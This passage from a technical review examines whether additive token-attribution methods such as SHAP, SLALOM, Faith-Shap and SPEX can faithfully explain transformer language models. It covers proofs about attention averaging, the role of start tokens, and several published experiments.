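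Shapley Sets gives each group a single score, so it no longer distinguishes between the tokens in a group. If the first token interacts with the second, and the second with the third, all three go into one group even if the first and third never interact directly. The method is therefore most useful for a model whose interactions stay within small clusters of features. In a transformer, attention normalises its weights over all visible tokens, so Shapley Sets would probably put the whole text in one group, with a score equal to the total change in the output.

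## Why attention does not add up token contributions

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to one. The word "perfect" written once therefore gives the same average as the word written ten times, whereas an additive model adds the word's weight again for every copy. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to prove that a simplified transformer cannot be an additive model, and concludes that explanations with one score per token cannot describe transformers accurately. The proof is correct for the simplified transformer, but it leaves out the start tokens and positional information that real language models have, so the conclusion depends more on the paper's experiments than on the theorem.

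### The proof

The simplified transformer is a classifier that outputs log odds, the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". With a single layer, the output depends on two vectors: the embedding $e_r$ at the position $r$ where the classifier reads (the first token in BERT, the last in GPT-2), and the attention output at that position. In symbols,

$$F=g\Bigl(e_r,\ \sum_j a_{rj}u_j\Bigr),$$

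where $g$ stands for everything after the attention step and may be any fixed function. The embeddings carry no information about position.

Now let the text be $k$ copies of one token. All copies have the same embedding, and therefore the same query, key and value vectors. Their attention scores all equal some number $s$, and the softmax gives each copy the weight $e^s/(k\,e^s)=1/k$. The attention output is then $k\cdot\frac1k u=u$. Both inputs to $g$ are the same for every $k$, so its output is too.

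An additive model's output would change by the token's weight when another copy of the token is added. Leemann and colleagues even allow this weight to depend on the token's position in the text. The attention model and the additive model can agree on all texts only if every weight from the second position onwards is zero, so the function they share must be constant or depend only on the first token. Adding attention heads doesn't change this, because each head also returns its own $u$ unchanged.

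The proof for deeper models is by induction. After the first layer, all $k$ positions hold the same vector, and that vector does not depend on $k$. The second layer and every later layer therefore start from the same situation as the first. In a left-to-right model, position $i$ averages over $i$ positions with weights of $1/i$, which gives the same result.

Suppose that the output is 2.5 for one or more copies of "perfect" and 0 for the empty text. When $k$ copies are added one at a time, the first adds 2.5 and the others add nothing. Each copy is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of $2.5/k$. With five copies, every score is 0.5. Deleting one copy or four leaves the output unchanged, whereas reading the scores as removal effects would imply drops of 0.5 and 2. The output falls by 2.5 only when the last copy is deleted.

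Leemann and colleagues observed a similar pattern in trained models. They generated data in which each occurrence of "perfect" adds 1.5 to the log odds, trained several models on it, and ran KernelSHAP on texts that repeated the word. For a fully connected network, each occurrence scored near 1.5 at every text length. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were above 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones, as would happen if a fixed total were divided among more copies.

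### Start tokens and positions

BERT's tokenizer puts a special token called CLS in front of every text, and many generative models have a similar beginning-of-sequence token. Leemann and colleagues treat CLS as an ordinary token in their theory. But the proof relies on texts that contain only one repeated token, and no text with CLS added in front meets that condition.

The argument fails if the sequence has a start token. If the start token has value 0, each of the $k$ copies of the repeated token has value 1, and attention is equal over all positions, then the average is $k/(k+1)$, which is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. A later part of the network can recover $k$ from the average $z$ as $z/(1-z)$.

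The same device works for an additive model. One number in the attention output can hold the start token's share of the attention, $1/(k+1)$, and another can hold the sum of the token weights divided by $k+1$. Dividing the second number by the first gives the sum of the weights. For the text "good bad good", with weights of 0.6 for "good" and −1.0 for "bad", the two numbers are 0.25 and 0.05, and the result is 0.2, the sum of the three weights. Because the vocabulary and the text length are both limited, only finitely many such pairs can occur, and a wide enough feed-forward network can return the right ratio for each. With a start token and no limit on width, a one-layer transformer can therefore represent additive models exactly. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) contains a closely related construction, in which the first layer of a left-to-right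 model recovers every token's absolute position from its attention to the start token.

Some positional encodings also avoid this limitation. An absolute encoding adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, so the copies are no longer identical. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that transformers with trainable absolute encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, including additive functions. Relative encodings instead adjust the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* that the adjusted weights still sum to one, so identical tokens stay identical through any number of layers. The repeated-token argument therefore holds for relative encodings as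 long as there is no start token.

Llama and many later models use rotary encoding, which represents relative position by rotating queries and keys. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that such models still distinguish absolute positions. It traced this to the rule that tokens attend only to earlier positions and to the signal that later layers read from the first token. Replacing the start token's embedding removed 40 per cent of that signal at early positions. Real models thus get positional information from the start token, but this does not show that they use it to add up token weights.

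Without a start token, real models can behave much as the proof requires. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer of the language models it examined did not distinguish a single token from a run of copies of that token. Some neurons in these models mark the first token as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of the text. The same neurons became highly active on repeated tokens.

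### Deleting tokens and masking them

The theorem compares texts of different lengths, so it applies when the value function deletes the missing tokens. If the value function replaces them with mask tokens, the length stays fixed. A head that attends equally to all $n$ positions then outputs $\frac1n$ times a sum of one term per position, and changing one token changes only its own term. Such a head is additive, even though its attention weights sum to one.

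Under masking, the interaction comes from unequal attention. Suppose a text has four positions and a real token receives four times the weight of a mask. Real tokens together receive $4/7\approx0.57$ of the attention when one is present, 0.80 with two, 0.92 with three and 1 with four. The first token adds 0.57 to this share and the fourth only 0.08, because each added token reduces the attention on the real tokens already present as well as on the masks.

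The theorem also has limited force against individual explanations, because it rules out a single additive formula for all texts up to some length, while a Shapley explanation concerns one text and its subsets. In a text without repeated tokens, such as "superb acting", the classifier's output could still be additive over those subsets. If a token occurs twice and has an effect of its own, the proof does apply, because one copy alone and both copies alone must give the same output. Even then, the proof shows only that an additive explanation cannot be exact, and the size of the error has to be measured.

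### Whether a network can learn to undo the average

Leemann and colleagues accept that a network with positional embeddings could in theory tell texts of different lengths apart, but argue that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the number of possible inputs has more than 4,500 digits. They cite a bound from learning theory on how many input–output pairs a two-layer network can represent, which grows roughly as the number of weights times a logarithm. For the BERT sizes they give, the bound is in the tens of millions. They conclude that realistic networks cannot undo the softmax for every input.

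This argument is wrong because the bound limits how many arbitrary outputs a network can memorise, and the outputs of an additive model are not arbitrary. For example, a linear function of a thousand numbers needs only a thousand weights to give the correct answer on infinitely many inputs. To undo the average, the network has to learn only one operation, division by the start token's share of attention, which it can also apply to texts outside its training data.

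Research on counting gives a better idea of how hard it is for a transformer to add up token contributions. The number of times a fixed token occurs in a text is itself an additive model, with a weight of 1 for that token and 0 for all others. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied a slightly harder task, in which the model must output how often the last token of a text has appeared. They note the same obstacle as Leemann and colleagues. Without positional embeddings, a text and the same text written twice give identical averages, so a transformer can compute proportions but not counts. They also note that an embedding that marks only the last position is enough to remove this obstacle.

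In one construction by Yehudai and colleagues, the last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are $c$ copies, each receives a weight of $1/c$, and the feed-forward network has to turn $1/c$ into $c$. They prove that to do this accurately enough to tell counts apart, the width of a network of the usual type must grow in proportion to the length $n$ of the text. No fixed network can therefore count this way in texts of unlimited length, but this growth is far slower than the exponential growth in the capacity argument.

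Long runs of copies are also hard because each extra copy changes the average less than the one before. In the start-token example, an 11th copy changes the average from 0.909 to 0.917, and a 101st changes it by less than 0.0001. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the final representations of two texts that differ only by one more copy of the last token become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer.

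Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count every token in texts of 50 to 200 tokens. The models did well with small vocabularies, but their errors rose as the vocabulary grew past the length of the embedding vector, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. More layers and heads delayed this but did not prevent it. The effect of vocabulary size applies to models that must be able to count any token, so it is less relevant to an additive model with fixed weights. More relevant here, models trained on texts of 50 tokens failed badly on longer ones, so they had not learned a general method of counting.

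Pretrained language models had similar trouble. Yehudai and colleagues asked four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters for an immediate numerical answer. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the texts grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic, did much better, though their errors also rose with length. Since the models have broadly the same architecture, this difference suggests that much of the outcome depends on training. Yehudai and colleagues left models with more than 100 billion parameters for later work.

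### Training transformers on additive data

Leemann and colleagues tested their claim on unmodified models, which kept their positional embeddings and, in the BERT models, the CLS token. They generated texts from ten words. "The", "we", "movie" and "watch" have weights of 0, and each makes up a sixth of the words on average. The others are rarer and have weights of 0.6 for "good", 1.0 for "best", 1.5 for "perfect", −0.6 for "ok", −1.0 for "bad" and −1.5 for "worst". The weights in a text add up to the true log odds of a positive label, and the label is drawn at random with those odds. An ideal learner would therefore learn an additive model.

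In one experiment, BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were trained and then given texts that repeated "perfect" more and more often. The true log odds rise by 1.5 with each added copy of the word. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers, while those of fully connected networks rose roughly linearly.

The result shows what these models learned, but it is weaker evidence about what they could represent. They were trained for five epochs of 5,000 texts each. Text lengths were drawn from a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 words and a maximum of 30, so about 96 per cent of the texts had between 10 and 20 words. The complete text "perfect perfect" would occur about once in a billion draws. For texts of 10 to 20 words, multiplying the average weight by 15 comes close to the true sum, so a model could fit most of the training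 data fairly well without learning the effect of length. Still, the fully connected networks extrapolated linearly, and the transformers did not. Transformers appear to learn averages rather than sums when either would fit the training data.

As another example, the table compares the log odds of a four-layer BERT for five short texts with those of a position-wise additive model, which can give a word a different weight in each position. The last column is for SLALOM, an alternative surrogate that Leemann and colleagues propose.

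| Text | BERT | Position-wise additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

The first four rows determine the additive model's weights. "Perfect" must contribute 2.5 in first position and 0 in second, and "worst" −2.6 in first position and 0.1 in second. For "worst perfect", the additive model therefore gives $-2.6+0=-2.6$, but BERT gives 0. (Leemann and colleagues print 2.6 for this row, which is the sum for the opposite order, "perfect worst".) BERT's outputs look like an average of the two words' scores.

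To see how well each surrogate fits more typical texts, Leemann and colleagues drew 10,000 new ones from the same ten-word distribution and fitted the surrogates to the trained models' outputs. These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Layers | Linear | Position-wise additive | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 20.3 | 48.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 24.8 | 54.3 | 22.2 |
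| GPT-2 | 6 | 32.7 | 57.1 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 25.7 | 54.4 | 20.3 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 28.3 | 44.4 | 10.8 |
| DistilBERT | 2 | 32.6 | 53.9 | 16.8 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 31.5 | 49.4 | 17.3 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 50.8 | 71.6 | 27.5 |
| BERT | 1 | 26.3 | 43.3 | 7.3 |
| BERT | 2 | 28.4 | 48.3 | 9.9 |
| BERT | 6 | 50.8 | 68.2 | 24.0 |
| BERT | 12 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 18.8 |

SLALOM has the smallest error in every row. Its advantage over the linear model is 45 to 72 per cent for the two BERT models but only 11 to 34 per cent for GPT-2. The results for the position-wise additive model are not useful for this comparison, because that model contains the linear model as a special case and so can fit at least as well. Its larger errors come from the fitting procedure, which had to estimate 300 weights and used a penalty that shrinks them towards zero.

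Whether these errors are large depends on how much the outputs vary. The word weights and frequencies give the true log odds a variance of $15\times0.373\approx5.6$. If the trained models' outputs vary about as much, even the largest linear error, 0.51, corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.91. The linear surrogate would then fit typical texts fairly well and fail mainly on unusual ones such as "perfect perfect".

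### SLALOM

SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, imitates a single attention head. Each token has a value $v_i$, which is the log odds it would produce alone, and an importance $s_i$, which determines how strongly it counts beside other tokens:

$$F=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}.$$

In one movie review that Leemann and colleagues explain this way, "the" has a positive value but very low importance, so it raises the output when it stands alone but has little effect when other words are present.

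A transformer can represent any SLALOM model. Its embeddings can store each token's value and importance, and one head can use the importance as its attention score and average the values. If a model follows SLALOM exactly, running it on each single token gives that token's value, and running it on pairs gives the differences in importance. For "worst perfect", an output of 0 lies 51 per cent of the way from −2.6 to 2.5, the values of the two words, so they have almost equal importance. Recovering the values and differences for a vocabulary of $m$ tokens takes $2m-1$ runs.

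Leemann and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial data generated by a SLALOM. The mean squared error between the original and recovered log odds was at most 0.00017, far below the errors in the table above. This confirms that transformers readily learn such functions, but the comparison with the table favors SLALOM because these models trained on 400,000 texts rather than 25,000.

SLALOM's output is a weighted average of token values, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of them. Therefore, no choice of importances can reproduce the earlier "not good" example, where the phrase's logit of −1.5 is below that of either word alone (−0.5 and 2). SLALOM captures competition for attention but misses interactions in which one word reverses another. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases. They also advise against using it for linear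 models, since it gives the same output for any number of copies of a token.

For users who want one score per token, they differentiate SLALOM's output with respect to the presence of token $i$, treated as a number between 0 and 1. At the full text, the derivative is

$$\alpha_i\,(v_i-F).$$

A token's score is positive if its value is above the current output $F$ and negative if it is below. Leemann and colleagues simplify the score to $v_i\exp(s_i)$, arguing that $F$ is the same for every token. But $F$ is multiplied by $\alpha_i$, which differs between tokens, so the simplification is guaranteed to preserve the tokens' ranking only if $F$ is near zero.

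The difference can change which token ranks first. Suppose token A has $\alpha=0.8$ and $v=2$, and token B has $\alpha=0.2$ and $v=3$, so the output is $F=2.2$. The shortcut scores A and B in the ratio 1.6 to 0.6, so it ranks A first and gives it a positive sign. The exact derivatives are −0.16 for A and +0.16 for B. Their signs and order are correct, since deleting A raises the output to 3 and deleting B lowers it to 2. The problem is greatest for confident classifications, where $F$ is far from zero.

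### Predicting the effect of removals

The main test on real text used movie reviews from IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Leemann and colleagues trained two-layer models for IMDB and six-layer models for Yelp on 5,000 reviews each. Most of these small classifiers had an accuracy of 86 to 90 per cent on 100 test reviews, but GPT-2's accuracy on IMDB was only 74 per cent.

Leemann and colleagues measured fidelity by removing up to ten random tokens from a review and using each explanation to predict the change in the log odds. The best version of SLALOM had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. LRP, LIME and the other methods with one score per token had similar errors. Leemann and colleagues suggest that these errors may be about as low as any linear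 explanation can achieve.

Part of the gap may come from the training examples. The winning version, SLALOM-fidel, was fitted to reviews with up to five tokens removed, which resemble the test cases, while KernelSHAP also has to fit nearly empty texts. SLALOM also has two numbers per token to adjust. Fitting an additive surrogate to the same lightly edited reviews would separate the benefit of SLALOM's form from that of its training examples.

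Most of the advantage disappears in deletion tests, which depend only on the order of the scores. The next table gives averages over the three models for deletion and for insertion, which adds the highest-scoring tokens first. Higher is better for deletion, and lower is better for insertion. SLALOM-eff is a faster version fitted to two-token texts, and both versions use the shortcut scores.

| Method | IMDB deletion | Yelp deletion | IMDB insertion | Yelp insertion |
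|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.094 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.502 | 0.242 |
| Gradient | 0.156 | 0.271 | 0.537 | 0.236 |

KernelSHAP equals or beats SLALOM in every column, and on Yelp deletion it is far ahead of the SLALOM version that best predicted the effect of removals. For these classifiers, then, giving each token a single additive score distorts the sizes of the scores much more than their order. KernelSHAP therefore works well enough for listing the most influential words, but its scores are not a reliable estimate of how much the output would change without them.

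Good deletion scores are also weak evidence that a surrogate matches the architecture. On a simple fully connected network with no attention, SLALOM-eff scored 0.960 on deletion, LIME 0.948 and KernelSHAP 0.802.

SLALOM saves computing time. With 5,000 samples per explanation, KernelSHAP took 11.6 seconds, LIME 3.9, SLALOM-fidel 3.8 and SLALOM-eff 2.0. Its two scores can also help find faults in a model. In a BERT model trained on IMDB, Leemann and colleagues found high importance and strongly negative values for harmless words such as "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised". They then turned a positive classification negative with four small edits involving such words, while leaving the review's meaning essentially unchanged.

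They also applied SLALOM to BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, and to two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For BLOOM, they checked how well the scores picked out the words human annotators had marked as important, and the results were about as good as for the small classifiers. This check did not test how well the scores predict the effect of removals, so the 70 per cent figure applies only to the small models.

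## How much single-token scores miss in language models

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for finding interactions in texts of up to about a thousand words. In its tests, with words masked at random, the best sum of single-word terms explained about 60 to 85 per cent of the variation in a movie-review classifier's output. For a small language model that answers questions about a text, a sum of single-word or single-sentence terms explained only about 30 to 50 per cent. Adding the interactions improved the fit on every task, but only slightly on some long texts.

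### What a sum can reproduce

Kang and colleagues measure fidelity by $R^2$ over random masks that keep each token with probability 1/2, so all $2^n$ subsets of a text's $n$ tokens count equally. They estimate it from 10,000 masks per text.

The Fourier transform of the value function shows how high an additive surrogate can score on this measure. It gives every set of tokens $T$ a coefficient

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

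For a non-empty set, this is half the difference between two averages: the average output when an even number of the tokens in $T$ are present, and the average when an odd number are. The variance of the output over all masks equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all non-empty sets. An additive surrogate can match the coefficients of single tokens but has none for larger sets, so the best possible fit is

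$$R^2_{\text{additive}}=\frac{\sum_{|T|=1}F(T)^2}{\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}F(T)^2}.$$

In the exclusive-or game from the "not unhappy" example, the average output is 1/2 whether or not a given token is present, so both single-token coefficients are zero. The pair's coefficient is $(0-1-1+0)/4=-1/2$, and its square, 1/4, is the entire variance. The best additive surrogate is therefore the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 on all four masks and has an $R^2$ of 0.

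For "not good", the squared coefficients are 1 for "not", 0.0625 for "good" and 0.5625 for the pair. The single words account for 1.0625 of the 1.625 total, which gives the same maximum of 65 per cent as before.

Question answering is often different because the model needs several facts at once. Suppose the output is 1 if all of $k$ sentences are present and 0 otherwise. All $2^k-1$ non-empty sets of sentences then have coefficients of the same size, and $k$ of these sets contain only one sentence. A sum of single-sentence terms therefore explains $k/(2^k-1)$ of the variance, which is 100 per cent for one sentence, 67 per cent for two and 43 per cent for three.

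The scores in the best additive fit are Banzhaf values. A token's Banzhaf value is its average contribution over all subsets of the other tokens, with each subset weighted equally. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each subset size. The two values are the same when a text has two tokens but can differ for longer texts.

Random masking of this kind damages a text heavily. In a 300-word review, nearly all masks keep between 124 and 176 words. $R^2$ over such masks does not measure how well the scores predict the effect of deleting only a few words. Leemann and colleagues tested this by removing up to ten tokens.

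### Scores for pairs of tokens

One remedy is to score pairs of tokens as well as single tokens. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that there is no single agreed way to do this because the natural versions of Shapley's axioms for pairs no longer determine the scores uniquely.

Three tokens are enough to show the problem. Let the output be 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, and suppose we want scores for tokens and pairs but not for the triple. Symmetry requires one score $a$ for every token and one score $b$ for every pair. Completeness requires $3a+3b=1$, which leaves $a$ free. Three indices from the literature choose as follows:

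| Index | Each token | Each pair | Sum of scores | Prediction for one token | Prediction for two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/6 | 1/6 |

The correct prediction in the last two columns is 0. The Shapley interaction index preserves each token's ordinary Shapley value, but its scores no longer sum to the change in the output. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, preserves that total. It gives each token its own dividend and distributes the dividends of all larger groups among the pairs. Faith-Shap also preserves the total, but it computes the scores by regression on the masked outputs with KernelSHAP's weights. It therefore extends the Shapley value, which is the best additive fit under those weights.

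Tsai and colleagues object that a Shapley–Taylor score for a single token depends only on what the token does in an otherwise empty text. In one of their examples, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, so the full team produces $11-55\times0.2=0$. Shapley–Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the game. Shapley–Taylor is still the right choice for measuring what a token does alone, but Faith-Shap predicts outputs better.

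Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a BERT classifier that reads the first two sentences of a movie review and predicts the probability that the review is positive. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had a score of +0.82.

Integrated Hessians extends IG to pairs of features by applying it twice: it treats each feature's IG score as a function of the input and computes IG scores for that function. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the IG score of $x_1$ is the function $x_1x_2/2$, and IG divides its value of 1/2 equally between the two features. It divides the score of $x_2$ the same way. The pair receives 1/2 in total and each feature receives 1/4 on its own, although neither has an effect without the other.

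All these methods require a lot of computation for long texts if they score every pair or triple. A text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, indices that included pairs were practical for at most 63 features, and indices that included sets of four were practical for at most 15.

### How SPEX finds interactions

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids listing every set by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large. The pattern of its masks makes it possible to locate them.

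The procedure starts with eight on–off switches and connects each word of the text to a random selection of them. The mask keeps or hides a word depending on whether an odd or even number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masks. The Fourier transform of the 256 outputs has 256 coefficients, each of which is the sum of $F(T)$ over a large group of sets. If only one set in a group has a large coefficient, the group's sum is close to that coefficient.

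SPEX next identifies the set by flipping a selection of words in all 256 masks, so that hidden words reappear and visible ones disappear, and rerunning the model. The flip reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if the selection contains an odd number of words from $T$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if $T$ consists of "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", flipping "never" alone reverses the sign, but flipping both words does not.

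Flipping one word at a time would identify $T$ but take one round per word. SPEX instead takes its selections from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to repair damaged messages. For a text of nearly 2,000 words, 55 selections are enough to identify a set of up to five words. They can also identify smaller sets when noise makes a few of the signs wrong.

SPEX runs the whole procedure with three different random connections between words and switches. When it identifies a set in one of them, it subtracts that set's contribution from all three, which may leave another set alone in its group. It repeats this until it finds no more sets. The surrogate is the sum of the terms found.

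The longest texts require 56 rounds (one without flips and 55 with them) of 256 masks for each of the three arrangements, or 43,008 model runs. Texts of 12 to 36 features require 21,504. For up to 14 features, the number of runs exceeds the number of possible masks, so the method has an advantage only on longer inputs.

### Fidelity on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues used 160 movie reviews, which a fine-tuned DistilBERT classified, and two sets of 100 questions, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and the features are words. For the reviews, the output is the logit for "positive". For the questions, it measures how probable the model's original answer remains after masking. These are the average values of $R^2$,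 with a dash where Faith-Shap was too expensive:

| Task | Features | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Faith-Shap with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Reviews | 128–255 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – | 0.82 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | 0.76 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
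| DROP | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | – | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – | 0.48 |
| DROP | 512–1023 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | −19.14 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | −2.28 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | 0.63 |

The SHAP column makes single-word scores look far worse than they are, since LIME and Banzhaf also give one score per feature. The cause is again completeness, which forces the Shapley surrogate's average prediction over random masks to be halfway between the outputs for the empty and full texts. Suppose these outputs are 0 and 5, and the outputs on randomly masked texts average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average prediction is then 2.5, which is 1.5 above the actual average, so $R^2$ cannot exceed $1-1.5^2/0.5^2=-8$.

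The Banzhaf column is the best guide to how well an additive surrogate can do, because Banzhaf values come from a regression on the same kind of masks as the test. Apart from estimation error, interactions account for everything this regression leaves unexplained, which is 38 per cent for reviews of 256 to 511 words. SPEX explains 14 of those 38 points, and the other 24 presumably come from interactions too small or too numerous for it to find.

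Single-word scores came closest to SPEX on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, where they explained 44 per cent of the variance and SPEX explained 48 per cent. The small gap is only weak evidence that the model handled those passages additively, since both methods left more than half of the variance unexplained. Single-word scores explained the most variance on the reviews, with 59 per cent even for the longest texts.

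Much of the gain comes from pairs. Faith-Banzhaf is a version of Faith-Shap that gives all masks equal weight and does not force the scores to match the empty and full texts. Using only pairs, it reached 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words, compared with 0.93 for SPEX. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, it scored 0.59, slightly above SPEX at 0.57.

For HotpotQA, single-sentence scores explained between 38 and 53 per cent of the variance. This is roughly what one would expect if the model needed two sentences together (67 per cent in the earlier calculation) or three (43 per cent). Kang and colleagues note that none of these questions requires more than three sentences to answer. The comparison is approximate because the probability of an answer doesn't jump from 0 to 1 when the last necessary sentence appears.

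Kang and colleagues also tested an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The prompt ends with a warning that pulling the lever may cause strain "as you haven't yet stretched". The correct answer is not to pull the lever, but Llama 3.2 3B gave that answer in only 11.8 per cent of 1,000 runs. SHAP gave "pulling" and "lever" the most negative scores and the words around them positive ones. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence negative scores and found a large interaction in "you haven't yet". When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, although the warning should have made the correct answer easier to find. The SPEX scores therefore pointed to a useful experiment.

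### ProxySPEX and fitted trees

Tens of thousands of runs for one explanation are too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to reach the same fidelity as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It relies on the observation that when a set of features interacts strongly, smaller sets within it usually do too. They took the sets with the largest Fourier coefficients in 20 examples of sentiment analysis and image captioning, and left out one feature at a time. In more than 80 per cent of cases, the coefficient of the smaller set was also among the largest.

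ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. It hides random subsets of the words and records the model's output for each.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. These are small decision trees, each trained on the errors that the previous ones left. One tree might ask whether "never" is present and, if so, whether "fails" is too.
3. It converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the fidelity of the full set on the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked this.
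4. If it improves the fit, a regression on the recorded outputs re-estimates the coefficients that remain.

Only the first step runs the language model. The trees approximate it with little compute, and they work well for interactions that build up one word at a time. They work less well for an exclusive-or, because splitting on either word alone leaves the average output at 1/2 on both sides and so doesn't improve the fit. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirm that the trees perform worse when large interactions don't contain smaller ones.

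The main tests used movie reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and two Llama models with 8 billion parameters answered the questions. The number of runs was between two and eight times $n\log_2 n$, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word text.

The additive comparison was LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Averaged over the tasks, ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than LASSO's. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped, as one would expect if LASSO was missing interactions. The original SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when the number of runs was near the top of the range tested. So when runs are limited, well-estimated single-word scores can be better than poorly estimated interactions.

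Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated each head as a feature, made it absent by setting its output to zero, and used the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history as the value function. They then used ProxySPEX and LASSO to choose which heads to remove from three early, three middle and three late layers. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate on new questions than those pruned with LASSO. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, also accounted for much more of the variation in the late layers than in the early ones. Single-head scores therefore miss interactions, as single-token scores do, and they appear to miss more near the output.

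### When a sum is enough

Whether an additive surrogate is adequate depends on what the features do in the prompt. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that cues in a prompt have largely additive effects on the output's logit. But *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested pairs of attributes in descriptions of people and found that, in most of 13 open models, the main pairs had effects beyond the sum of the attributes' separate effects. It also warns that an apparent interaction between two attributes may involve a third.

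Researchers often use additive surrogates to attribute an answer to source passages. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a sparse linear model to do this. If the answer depends on only one passage, a sum can describe the output exactly, and that passage's score equals the effect of removing it.

The surrogate becomes less accurate if two passages contain the same answer. If the output is 1 when at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise, the best additive fit explains 67 per cent of the variance and gives each passage a score of 1/2. Yet when both are present, removing either one alone does not change the output. The scores may still be enough for a list of supporting sources, because both passages do support the answer, but determining whether the answer would change if one source were removed also requires the interaction. The HotpotQA results suggest that additive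 surrogates are also a poor choice when an answer combines facts from several passages.

There is little evidence on large current models. All the above $R^2$ figures for text come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and fidelity may differ for larger ones.

### Changed prompts and distilled models

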